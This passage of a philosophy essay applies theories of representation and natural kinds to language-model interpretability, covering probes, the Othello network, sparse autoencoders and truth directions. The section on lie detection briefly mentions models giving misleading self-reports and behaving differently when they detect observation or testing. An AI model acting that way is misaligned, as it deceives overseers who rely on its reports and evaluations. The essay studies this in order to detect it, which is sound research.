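Ruth Millikan based such functions on evolutionary history. The neuron helped the frog's ancestors survive because the specks it responded to were mostly flies, so its function is to guide the tongue to flies. This account allows for error, because a neuron that fires at a pellet fails at its function, much as a heart does when it stops pumping. The best-known objection is Donald Davidson's *Swampman*, an exact copy of a human being that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp. Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but on Millikan's theory his states would represent nothing, because they have no evolutionary history.

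A state's selection history may also leave its content vague. Flies fed the frog's ancestors, so reading the state as "fly" or as "food" explains their survival equally well. Other philosophers in this tradition care more about how an organism produces the state than about how it uses it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that some of them deny that a state misrepresents when the environment is merely uncooperative. They would presumably say that the neuron represented the pellet correctly. Appealing to selection makes errors possible, but supporters of this approach disagree about which events are errors.

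Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory relies less on evolution. It starts from *task functions*, outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual going. An internal state has content if the system uses the state's relation to the world to perform the task. Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they acquire it as he learns from his successes and failures.

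Yetman thinks Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost every time, but they still have a map. Yetman requires only that a representation enable *robust* behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. Shea could reply that the map got its content from people who used it properly. The reply matters because Shea needs success to explain why the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet. Robustness can't explain this, because the frog snaps at pellets very robustly.

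Shea allows two kinds of exploitable relation, correlation and *structural correspondence*. Other philosophers have built whole theories on structural correspondence, which is a mapping in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, so the network resembles a map. In several models of route-planning, the rat runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. This helps explain how an animal can represent a place it isn't currently sensing, which is hard to explain with a theory based on covariation.

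The main objection is that such correspondences are easy to find. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that distances in the frog's neural activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. He therefore sets two further conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and the system's success must depend on how well that structure matches what it is supposed to represent. The colours of neurons would fail the first condition, because no process in the brain responds to them. The match with the asteroids would fail the second, because the frog's success doesn't depend on it.

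Evidence from language models often meets neither condition, or only the first. Abdou and colleagues found that similarities among a model's activations for colour words modestly match the similarities among the colours. The model might only be tracking how people use colour words, which has a similar structure because people see colours. Merullo and colleagues went further by extracting a vector from a model that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and, when added elsewhere, turned "China" into "Beijing". The processing is therefore sensitive to a relation between activations, although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the relation helps because it matches geography or because it matches text.

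Frances Egan holds that theorists add content when they explain a system, and that its physical states have no content of their own. On this view, "fly detector" may suit an ecologist and "speck detector" a physiologist, and there may be no further fact about which is right. The same would apply to the labels on latents. Wu replies that theorists still need to say which physical systems can be explained in this way. We don't attribute content to a puddle, presumably because of something about the puddle itself. Egan's view is natural for pragmatists about interpretability, but they still need a test for when talk of representation is useful.

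William Ramsey has argued most forcefully that a state should count as a representation only if it does something that only a representation does. In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation between input and output. According to Yetman, Ramsey complained that this usage turns a theory of representation into a theory of whatever is causally relevant, "an utterly vacuous outlook". Yetman illustrates the point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses it to find out about ink, so it represents streets and not ink.

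### Training in place of evolution

A neural network has a history of feedback, although it doesn't inherit its weights from ancestors that survived. Training keeps the changes that reduce the loss, which is the sort of stabilising process that Shea's theory requires. We also know the loss function exactly, whereas biologists have to reconstruct what helped frogs survive. However, it is difficult to say what the training has stabilised.

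Bender and Koller raised the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

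Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard, and a language model still names Warsaw as the capital. The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next token, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, favours the second description. The loss depends on which token comes next in the training text, so where people usually write something false, the model gets a better score for writing it too.

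Later training changes the feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the second network's ratings. People often prefer an answer because it is true, so truth can help explain why a disposition survived. But they also prefer answers that merely sound true, and the ratings don't separate the two. Training can therefore serve as a form of selection, but the representational contents it supports may differ between stages. Even a model trained only on text can represent more than text, because a good match between its internal states and the world could explain why it does well on text.

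Harding points out that people also use models for tasks that nobody trained them on, such as new ones described in the prompt. She avoids the problem by stipulating the task. She then claims that a state represents a property *for* that task, and the researcher defines what counts as success.

Wu raises a more basic doubt about whether language models have clearly begun to use states as representations. Theories like Millikan's assume that a system already does this. They explain which content a state has, but not how a physical system starts to use states as representations. The doubt is fair for a network that began as random numbers, but experimenters can test whether a trained network uses a state in the right way without knowing when it began to do so.

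### Harding's three conditions

Harding turned three conditions that philosophers widely accept into experiments, one for each condition. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about that property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. She presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

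A probe tests whether an activation *h* carries information about a property *Z*. It succeeds if it can predict *Z* from *h* on inputs it wasn't trained on. Its average error can't be lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*), the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *h* is known, so a low error guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between *h* and *Z*.

Researchers test whether a system uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the system performs worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the rest of the network reads the property. Harding uses probes as a proxy for the rest of the network. The intervention must make every plausible probe's predictions of the property less certain, which in practice means training several probes and checking them all. She suggests using only small linear probes, at least provisionally,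 so that they don't extract more information than the network could.

One activation also carries information about many properties, and an intervention aimed at one can damage information about another. In the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". If researchers remove the information that "man" is singular, they may also damage the information about which words belong together, and either loss could make the model prefer "wave". Harding's control condition requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings after the intervention as before. Researchers can't check every property, but they can check many because probes take little compute. They can also compare their intervention with random changes of the same size.

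For an internal state to count as representing a property, intervening on that state must make the output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model probably no longer distinguishes singular from plural. If it changes the prediction to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model may do worse on its task, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

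To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with an error in the model's output, change the activation so that the probes read the true value, and see whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make it more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

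Yetman's conditions also include information and use, but they leave out misrepresentation. The frog example suggests that we should keep it as a condition. Without some account of error, we can always widen a latent's label to cover whatever the latent responds to.

### A board inside a network

The best-known test case is a small network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was given only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal next moves. The proposed explanation is that it keeps track of the board internally.

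Harding's first condition is information. Probes could recover the state of each square from the network's activations. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to do this well, but Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear ones by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

If a network stores "mine" and "yours" along a direction, a linear probe for "black" will fail even though the information is all there. Suppose one number is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and a second number is 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black exactly when the product of these numbers is 1. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers together, and no weighted sum separates the two cases in which the product is 1 from the two in which it is −1.

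Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. The warning is sound, but the case is also encouraging because the choice of labels made a measurable difference. Another weakness of probes is that they can sometimes succeed on networks with random weights, so their scores need a baseline for comparison.

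The second condition is use. Li and colleagues altered the activations partway through the computation so that the probes read a board with one disc flipped. The network's predictions then shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. Harding calls this a *modify* intervention. It is a sharper test than ablation because the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal and which illegal. To meet the control condition as well, the intervention must barely change the readings for the other squares and for whose turn it is.

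The predictions also followed the altered board when no legal game could reach it. This counts against the main rival explanation, that the model relies on what Yetman describes as a kind of memorised look-up table. A table of past games would have no entry for an impossible board.

The third condition, possible misrepresentation, has weaker support. After the intervention, the activation indicates a board that doesn't match the moves in the network's input, and the network makes the errors one would expect. Undoing the change removes the errors. So an activation can misrepresent the board, which is all that Harding's condition strictly requires. A more informative test would find positions where the unaltered network predicts an illegal move, check whether the probes decode a square incorrectly there, and see whether correcting that square fixes the prediction. This would show whether misrepresentation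 explains the network's own mistakes.

The sequence of moves determines the board, so we can't tell from covariation whether the network represents the board or only the sequence. Shea's theory favours the board, because the network did well in training to the extent that it predicted legal moves, and the position on the board determines which moves are legal. This case is clearer than the Warsaw one because most of Li and colleagues' training games consisted of random legal moves, and in such games the likely continuations are the correct ones.

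### Information that has little effect

The Othello network used the information that probes could read from it, but decodable information isn't always used. Signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before it can use that information, as Baker and colleagues point out. Other information is easy to decode but has no effect on behaviour.

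Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) measures a gap of this sort in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found a direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary. They did this by averaging, across a thousand prompts, how small changes to an activation affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, it answered "Rugby".

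The swap shows that these directions affect the answer, but other parts of the activation might carry the same concept and affect the answer just as much. To find out, the researchers built a fuller vector for each concept. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to a request such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a part built from 16 of the token directions and a remainder. The first part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, so it was roughly a quarter of the vector's length.

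They repeated the swap with each part separately, scaling the parts to the same size so that the larger one had no advantage. They counted a trial as a success if the new item, which had started outside the model's ten most likely answers, reached the top five.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% |
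| The part built from token directions (6–7% of variance) | 59% |
| The remainder (about 93% of variance) | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the token directions. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant directions at their original values for the rest of the computation.

Most of what distinguishes "soccer" from other concepts in these activations therefore has almost no influence on which sport the model names. A probe trained to recognise the concept could rely entirely on this part of the activations and presumably be very accurate. It would meet Harding's information condition, but anyone using it to tell what the model was about to report would be relying on something that barely affects the report.

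The percentages are less surprising than they look, because the researchers chose the token directions for their effect on output. It is still informative that such a small part of the vector produces nearly all of the effect. The experiment also tests only one use, naming the concept. In another experiment, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared among the prominent token directions. When the researchers asked when the events took place, it did appear. The model used the tense in both cases, but put it in a form it could report only when the question required it. The same information may have no effect in one task and be essential in another, which is a good reason to follow Harding in defining use relative to a task.

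### From representations to beliefs

Some researchers hope to use such methods to catch models lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a lie is usually a statement the speaker believes to be false. A lie detector that works from activations therefore needs to identify beliefs, which are more than representations.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability should aim at *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. A latent for fire might show that a model is processing something to do with fire, but not whether the model represents that the house *is* on fire, believes this or intends to bring it about. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are currently active from those that are merely available, such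 as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's active attitudes would be in its activations and the others in its weights, so a method that reads only activations would miss most of what a model believes.

He proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a complete log is impossible in practice, because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but thinks partial logs are feasible.

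Herrmann and Levinstein set out what an internal state would have to do to count as a belief. As Friedman and Duede summarise them, the standards are:

- *Accuracy*: the states are generally true, at least where we would expect the system to know.
- *Coherence*: they fit together, so that the system doesn't treat both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity*: the system represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
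- *Use*: the states guide what the system does.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief.

Researchers have mostly looked for such states by training probes on the activations for true and false sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". Azaria and Mitchell reported early success with a probe trained on affirmative sentences, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Marks and Tegmark used better datasets and found that large models have a direction for truth that carries over from one dataset to another. They could make a model treat a true statement as false by intervening on this direction. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that separates true from false in general and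 one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. These results strengthen the case for accuracy and uniformity. The interventions are also relevant to use, but Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence on use unclear.

Friedman and Duede doubt that more probing will settle the matter. In any set of test sentences, many properties nearly coincide with truth, such as being common knowledge or being what experts think, and a probe might have found one of these instead. They also point out that probes can't distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. Throughout a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, cohere with other acceptances and occur across many subjects, so it could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests.

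We tell belief from acceptance in people by changing the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that any claim about a model's beliefs must rest on its behaviour across many contexts. They propose varying the prompts, system instructions, available tools and earlier conversation. They think scientists can answer many practical questions this way without deciding whether models have beliefs at all.

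The obvious reply is that different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, which is why people wanted to look inside models. Friedman and Duede themselves acknowledge that models' reports about their own workings are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. These are the cases where a lie detector matters most. Goldstein and Levinstein add that with language models, unlike people, we have "perfect internal access". This is an overstatement, because we can have access to every number in a model without knowing what the numbers represent.

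A better reply accepts the demand for varied contexts and applies it to internal states as well. Williams and colleagues argue that behaviour and mechanism are complementary, since researchers can use behaviour to identify what needs explaining and to choose between hypotheses. To distinguish belief from acceptance, for example, researchers could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the internal state that seems to mark a statement as true changes. Then they could keep the stakes the same and change the evidence. A belief should respond mainly to the evidence, while an acceptance should also shift with the stakes. Friedman and Duede are right that nobody would think of this experiment by studying activations alone. But a model that had noticed it was being tested might give the same answers in every condition, and then a difference could show up only in the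 internal readings.

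## Natural kinds and the claim that features are found, not imposed

Experiments on beliefs or on the Othello board start from an internal state that researchers have already chosen. They can show that the network uses this state, but not that the state is one of the network's own parts, because another way of dividing the same activations might pass the same tests. So it matters whether a network has natural divisions, or "joints", an image Sharkey and colleagues borrowed.

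In Plato's *Phaedrus* (265e), Socrates says that we should divide things at their natural joints, not hack through them like a clumsy butcher. Philosophers now use this image for *natural kinds*, groupings that reflect how the world is divided and not only how we choose to sort it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives samples of zinc as an example, and culinary vegetables as a grouping that reflects human interests. A shared name doesn't guarantee a natural kind, since "jade" covers two different minerals.

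Some interpretability researchers describe features in a similar way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines them as units of representation that cannot be disentangled further and compares them to cells.

### What makes a kind natural

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam inspired the view that a natural kind has an essence, an underlying nature that makes something a member of that kind. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, and a yellow metal with a different atomic number wouldn't be gold even if it looked just like it. The chemical elements suit this view because they have sharp boundaries. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom lies in between. Directions in activation space have no such gaps, because there is another direction between any two.

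W. V. Quine cared more about how kinds let us reason from known cases to new ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "water" and "dog" with "things that make a noise when stepped on". If you learn something about one dog's anatomy, you can expect it of other dogs, but you can infer little else about a thing from the fact that it makes a noise when stepped on.

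Richard Boyd explained why such reasoning works for biological species, whose members vary too much to share an essence. Their properties cluster because some mechanism, such as interbreeding, keeps them together. Training similarly keeps a feature's properties together. A direction that detected Arabic script but made Korean more likely would increase the loss, so training would tend to correct it. Khalidi, in *Cognitive Kinds*, drops the requirement for such a mechanism and treats kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties with systematic causal links to many others. He allows artificial kinds, including kinds of AI system. His account suits neural networks, but almost every neuron in a network affects many others, so causal links are evidence of a kind only if they also support generalisations.

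John Dupré thinks that the world really divides into kinds in many ways. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies and botanists don't, and he considers both classifications legitimate. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of neural networks. They see no reason to expect a single true decomposition of a network, just as biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the true one. If they are right, a small SAE and a large one could return different latents without either being wrong. This pluralism is still a form of realism, because the members of each group must really have something in common.

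Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* comes closer to pragmatism. He argued that beliefs are real enough if they pick out a pattern that lets us predict behaviour without tracking every physical detail, even if they don't correspond to separate objects in the brain. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, applies this to concepts in language models, and warns that a pattern may come from the probe that finds it. If you pick out the zeros at prime positions in an endless row of zeros, the primes come from your rule for picking, not from the row.

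### Why a good fit is not enough

SAEs learn to reconstruct activations accurately, but this accuracy does not show that their latents are the right ones. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" illustrates the problem. Something is *grue* if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before 2100 is blue.

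"Grue" means green if examined before 2100 and blue otherwise, and "bleen" swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with these words would find "green" as contrived as we find "grue", because they would have to define it as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that we should project the categories we have projected successfully before. Quine's was that green emeralds really are more alike than grue ones.

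Activations pose the same problem. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network represents "cat" by the direction (1, 0) and "dog" by (0, 1). A researcher could instead use the sum and difference of these directions, scaled to length 1, which are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

| Text mentions | Activation | Code in cat and dog | Code in sum and difference | Size of the two codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
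| A cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1.41 |
| A dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 and 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 and 1.41 |

Either pair rebuilds every activation exactly. (The last column adds up the entries, ignoring signs. An SAE can't have negative entries, so it would need an extra latent for the reversed difference, but the totals would be the same.) Calling the sum a mixture of cat and dog doesn't favor either pair, because "cat" is also the scaled sum of the other two directions.

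A preference for sparse codes can decide between the two. If each text mentions only one animal, the cat-and-dog code is smaller. If a share *q* of the texts mention both, its average size is 1 + *q*, while the size of the sum-and-difference code is always 1.41. Once more than about 41% of the texts mention both animals, the sum-and-difference code is smaller, even though the network hasn't changed.

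Another reasonable preference gives a different answer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. If half the texts mention only a cat and the other half only a dog, all the variation lies along the difference between the two, so PCA returns that difference first.

Predictive success doesn't settle the matter either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies Goodman's riddle to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Networks may rely on features that predict the right label but make no sense to people. Buckner thinks some of these could be real properties that only an "alien" form of perception can detect, and others could be artefacts like lens flares, which help predict where the sun is but aren't part of the scene.

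### What could justify a preference for sparse codes?

The best reason to prefer sparse codes is that superposition works only for features that are usually absent. But this doesn't show that the sparsest code recovers those features.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, discusses a case where sparsity favours an unnatural category. Suppose an SAE has one latent for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both fire whenever "Lily" appears. The code is sparser if only the "Lily" latent fires on that name and also encodes that it is a woman's name. The general latent then stands for "women's names other than Lily", which is as odd a category as grue. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability, and suggest that the shortest total description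 might be a better target. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies that idea to a network's weights.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the strongest defence of sparsity. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a stock of *M*, and that no activation has two different sparse codes. They then prove that this stock is hard to replace:

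- No other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than *K* entries.
- A smaller dictionary needs at least 2*K* entries for some activation.
- A dictionary of the same size that also uses at most *K* entries must be the same one in a different order.

They give an informal version of the argument. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would then need a second word, "nosidewalk". "Tree" and "sidewalk" are the better vocabulary because they are also two words, but a lone tree takes only one of them to describe.

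The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires every set of *K* features to occur together somewhere, in endlessly varied proportions. Smith's coloured shapes break this condition because no shape is both wholly red and wholly blue, so the theorem doesn't determine whether six features or nine is right. The condition that sparse codes are unique can also fail. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard guarantee that codes with up to *m* entries are unique if every set of 2*m* directions is independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Three directions in a plane meet this condition only for codes with one entry. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn satisfy such conditions.

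Peng and colleagues also start from a version of the strong linear hypothesis, since they assume that features account for the whole activation. Smith has since written that he should have been more confident in rejecting the strong hypothesis. Peng and colleagues don't claim that the theorem shows atomic features exist, and they note that such a strong conclusion could count against the hypothesis it rests on.

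They therefore tested the theory. It predicts, among other things, that when absorption breaks up a general latent as SAEs get larger, the latent should return once they are large enough to hold the general feature and the specific ones separately. The team trained SAEs of increasing size on two models' embeddings of whole texts. In one series, they looked for a latent that fires on anything starting with "a" and checked whether it fired on items starting with "ab". It fired on 96% of those items in the SAE with 512 latents, 24% in the one with 2,048, and 95% in the one with 131,072.

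This is good evidence that at least some grue-like latents come from SAEs that are too small or too sparse. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per text as the largest ones, but researchers studying a real model don't know the right number in advance. The result is also from embeddings, and Peng and colleagues say the residual stream still needs testing.

### From a structured world to features

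Even if a sparse code is unique, it might be a unique description of something unimportant. To conclude that features are natural kinds, a realist needs a longer argument:

1. Developers train networks on data from a world with its own structure.
2. A network that has to predict this data compactly does better if it tracks that structure.
3. The right method recovers what the network tracks.
4. So the features that the method recovers are natural kinds.

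Almost all human languages have words for such things as knees, rivers and drinking. Peng and colleagues see this as a hint of shared structure, and suggest that different AI models, and perhaps people, draw on a common stock of "platonic atoms". But people everywhere also have similar bodies and needs, which would explain many of the shared words. A language model learns from what people write, so it learns our interests along with the world's structure. For example, tracking which foods cooks count as vegetables would help a model predict recipes.

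Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why training a model to predict text should favour internal states that track things in the world. The training text describes the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways and many languages. If the model connects all these descriptions to one internal state, whatever it learns from one helps it with the others. They also point to *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if a compact rule had replaced the memorised examples.

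Beckmann and Queloz also give the sceptic's reply that any system which compresses data well will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, whether or not those variables represent it. They answer that steering shows the model using the bridge latent, which partly addresses the objection. Good prediction also may not require a compact rule. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report later findings that the Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. If so, the board is a good summary of what the network tracks, but the network's natural divisions may be those between the heuristics.

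The weakest step is the one from what a network tracks to what a method recovers. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that had good latents for refusing harmful requests when trained on chats, but not when trained on general text. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* sets the stricter standard that a model's true features should depend on its weights and be recognisable without the full dataset.

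Peng and colleagues respond to the point about training text with a theory in which an SAE of limited size recovers the features most common in its data, much as botanists in Norway and Kenya list different plants without disagreeing about species. This explains why a latent might be missing, but not why SAEs lose some information altogether. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers ran GPT-4 on copies of its activations made by an SAE with 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

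Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "natural kind" could mean a division in the world or a division in the network, and neither has to match a human concept.

| Example | Division in the world? | Division in the network? | Human concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc | Yes | Plausibly, if the model has read enough chemistry | Yes |
| Culinary vegetables | No | Plausibly, if the model has read enough recipes | Yes |
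| A chemical structure that a protein model relies on and no chemist has described | Yes | Yes | No |
| A part of a model that directs attention to recent tokens | No | Yes | Only since researchers found it |
| "Women's names other than Lily" | No | Possibly only in the SAE | No |

The third column matters most to someone who wants to explain a network. A network could have real parts that track human conventions, and finding them would be a discovery about the network even though the conventions aren't natural kinds. But a scientist who hopes to learn chemistry from a protein model also needs the second column.

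### Are features the atoms of meaning?

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about whether word meanings have basic parts. *Holists* think that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. "King" would then mean what it does partly because it is near "queen" and "prince". SAEs suggest an alternative, in which "king" is a combination of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

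Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that SAEs don't prove the alternative just by rebuilding an activation by adding latents together. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical, and you could rebuild the printed words by combining them. But the strips wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings. He looks at the latents' labels instead, because labels that make sense are better evidence than reconstruction.

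Grindrod chose a favourable example, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where only four latents from Bricken and colleagues' SAE contributed noticeably. They represented forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. The latent for "grow" contributed the most, so the analysis explains the meaning of "growing" mainly in terms of "grow" itself. A random sample of latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B included ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and sports injuries, which are hardly basic components of other meanings. The largest SAEs have more latents than a language has words, and he thinks nothing about such a large dictionary forces its latents to be fundamental.

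Peng and colleagues' later results weaken this last point, because their largest SAE kept general latents alongside specific ones, such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". But their mathematics brings back an older objection from Jerry Fodor, who asked what remains of the meaning of "red" if you take away "colour". The remainder doesn't seem to be a possible meaning.

Suppose a network represents "colour" by (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the colour is red, so a red thing gives (1, 1). We could equally say that red adds (−1, 1) and that colour counts double in red things, because 2 × (1, 0) + (−1, 1) is also (1, 1). The two descriptions are identical for things of other colours. They use the same number of entries and their latents fire on the same texts, but they differ on what red adds to colour. Peng and colleagues prove that large enough SAEs recover *when* such features fire, at least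 for the common ones, but accept that the features' directions aren't strictly unique. We therefore can't read a unique set of components for "red" from its direction.

Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words, and that holists can add them to the network of similarities. He acknowledges that there are infinitely many directions between any two features, which complicates this because a network of similarities needs separate nodes. He replies that most directions mean nothing, since we don't expect to find a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning.

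His argument counts against treating features as atoms of *meaning*, but a latent for air conditioning could still be a real part of the model. Holism makes it harder to say when two networks have the same feature. If a feature's meaning depends on its neighbours, a change anywhere could affect what every feature means, a problem that Millière and Buckner call radical holism. Grindrod and his co-authors had earlier proposed that two networks capture a word's meaning similarly to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Researchers could compare features the same way, but the match would be a matter of degree.

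### Four tests

The accounts of natural kinds disagree about what kinds are, but together they suggest four tests for a proposed feature.

A feature should have its own causal role, as Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts imply. Bricken and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, made this sort of claim when they called several of their latents "functionally specific causal units". This requirement can separate "cat" from the sum of cat and dog, even though both fit the activations. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes only the cat coordinate as input, subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU. If we push the activation one unit along "cat", the neuron's output rises by 0.5 whether we start from (0, 0) or from a dog, at (0, 1). If we push one unit along the sum instead, the output rises by 0.71 when we start with a cat but by only 0.21 when we start with a dog. We can predict the effect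 of "cat" without knowing the dog coordinate, but to predict the effect of the sum we also have to know the difference between the two coordinates. This is a reason to prefer "cat" that doesn't depend on sparsity. If another neuron takes the sum as input, perhaps to detect pets, then the sum has a causal role too, and Dupré's view that there are many sets of joints would describe the network better.

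Quine also requires a feature to support predictions about new cases. These must be cases where rival categories lead to different predictions, because more cases of the same sort can't rule out a category like "grue", which passes every test until 2100. To find out whether a latent stands for women's names, researchers should try it on "Lily" rather than on more instances of "Mary". The prediction should also go beyond the evidence used to pick out the latent. If researchers labelled it from the texts that activate it, they could try to predict what will happen when they remove it.

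If a feature belongs to the network, it shouldn't depend on the method used to find it. An SAE, a probe and a decomposition of the weights make different assumptions, so agreement among them is stronger evidence for a feature than agreement among three SAEs. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption, such as that features are directions. Disagreement doesn't always rule a feature out, since two methods may describe the network at different levels.

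Finally, a feature should recur. If repeated SAE runs on the same network return it, it probably isn't an accident of one run. If it also appears in other networks, the cause may be something in the data or the world, although it could also be a design that the networks share. Failure to recur across networks is evidence against a kind in the world, but not against a kind in that network, because a part can be real even if only one network has it. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one they trained. A realist needs to explain the other 30%, whereas a pragmatist could accept a much lower match rate if the latents predicted what the network does.

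## Whether the same features turn up again

Researchers have tested whether features recur by repeating the search with a different SAE dictionary size, a different random initialization, or a different network. How often the same features turn up depends on which of these changes and on how similar two latents must be to count as the same.

### Larger dictionaries

Latents tend to divide as dictionaries grow, which researchers call *feature splitting*. One of Bricken and colleagues' smaller SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A realist can accept this, because a coarse description and a detailed one can both be accurate, like a map of towns and a map of streets.

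Feature absorption is a harder problem, because a larger dictionary can change what a general latent covers. For example, if the larger dictionary has a latent for "Lily", its latent for women's names may not fire on that name.

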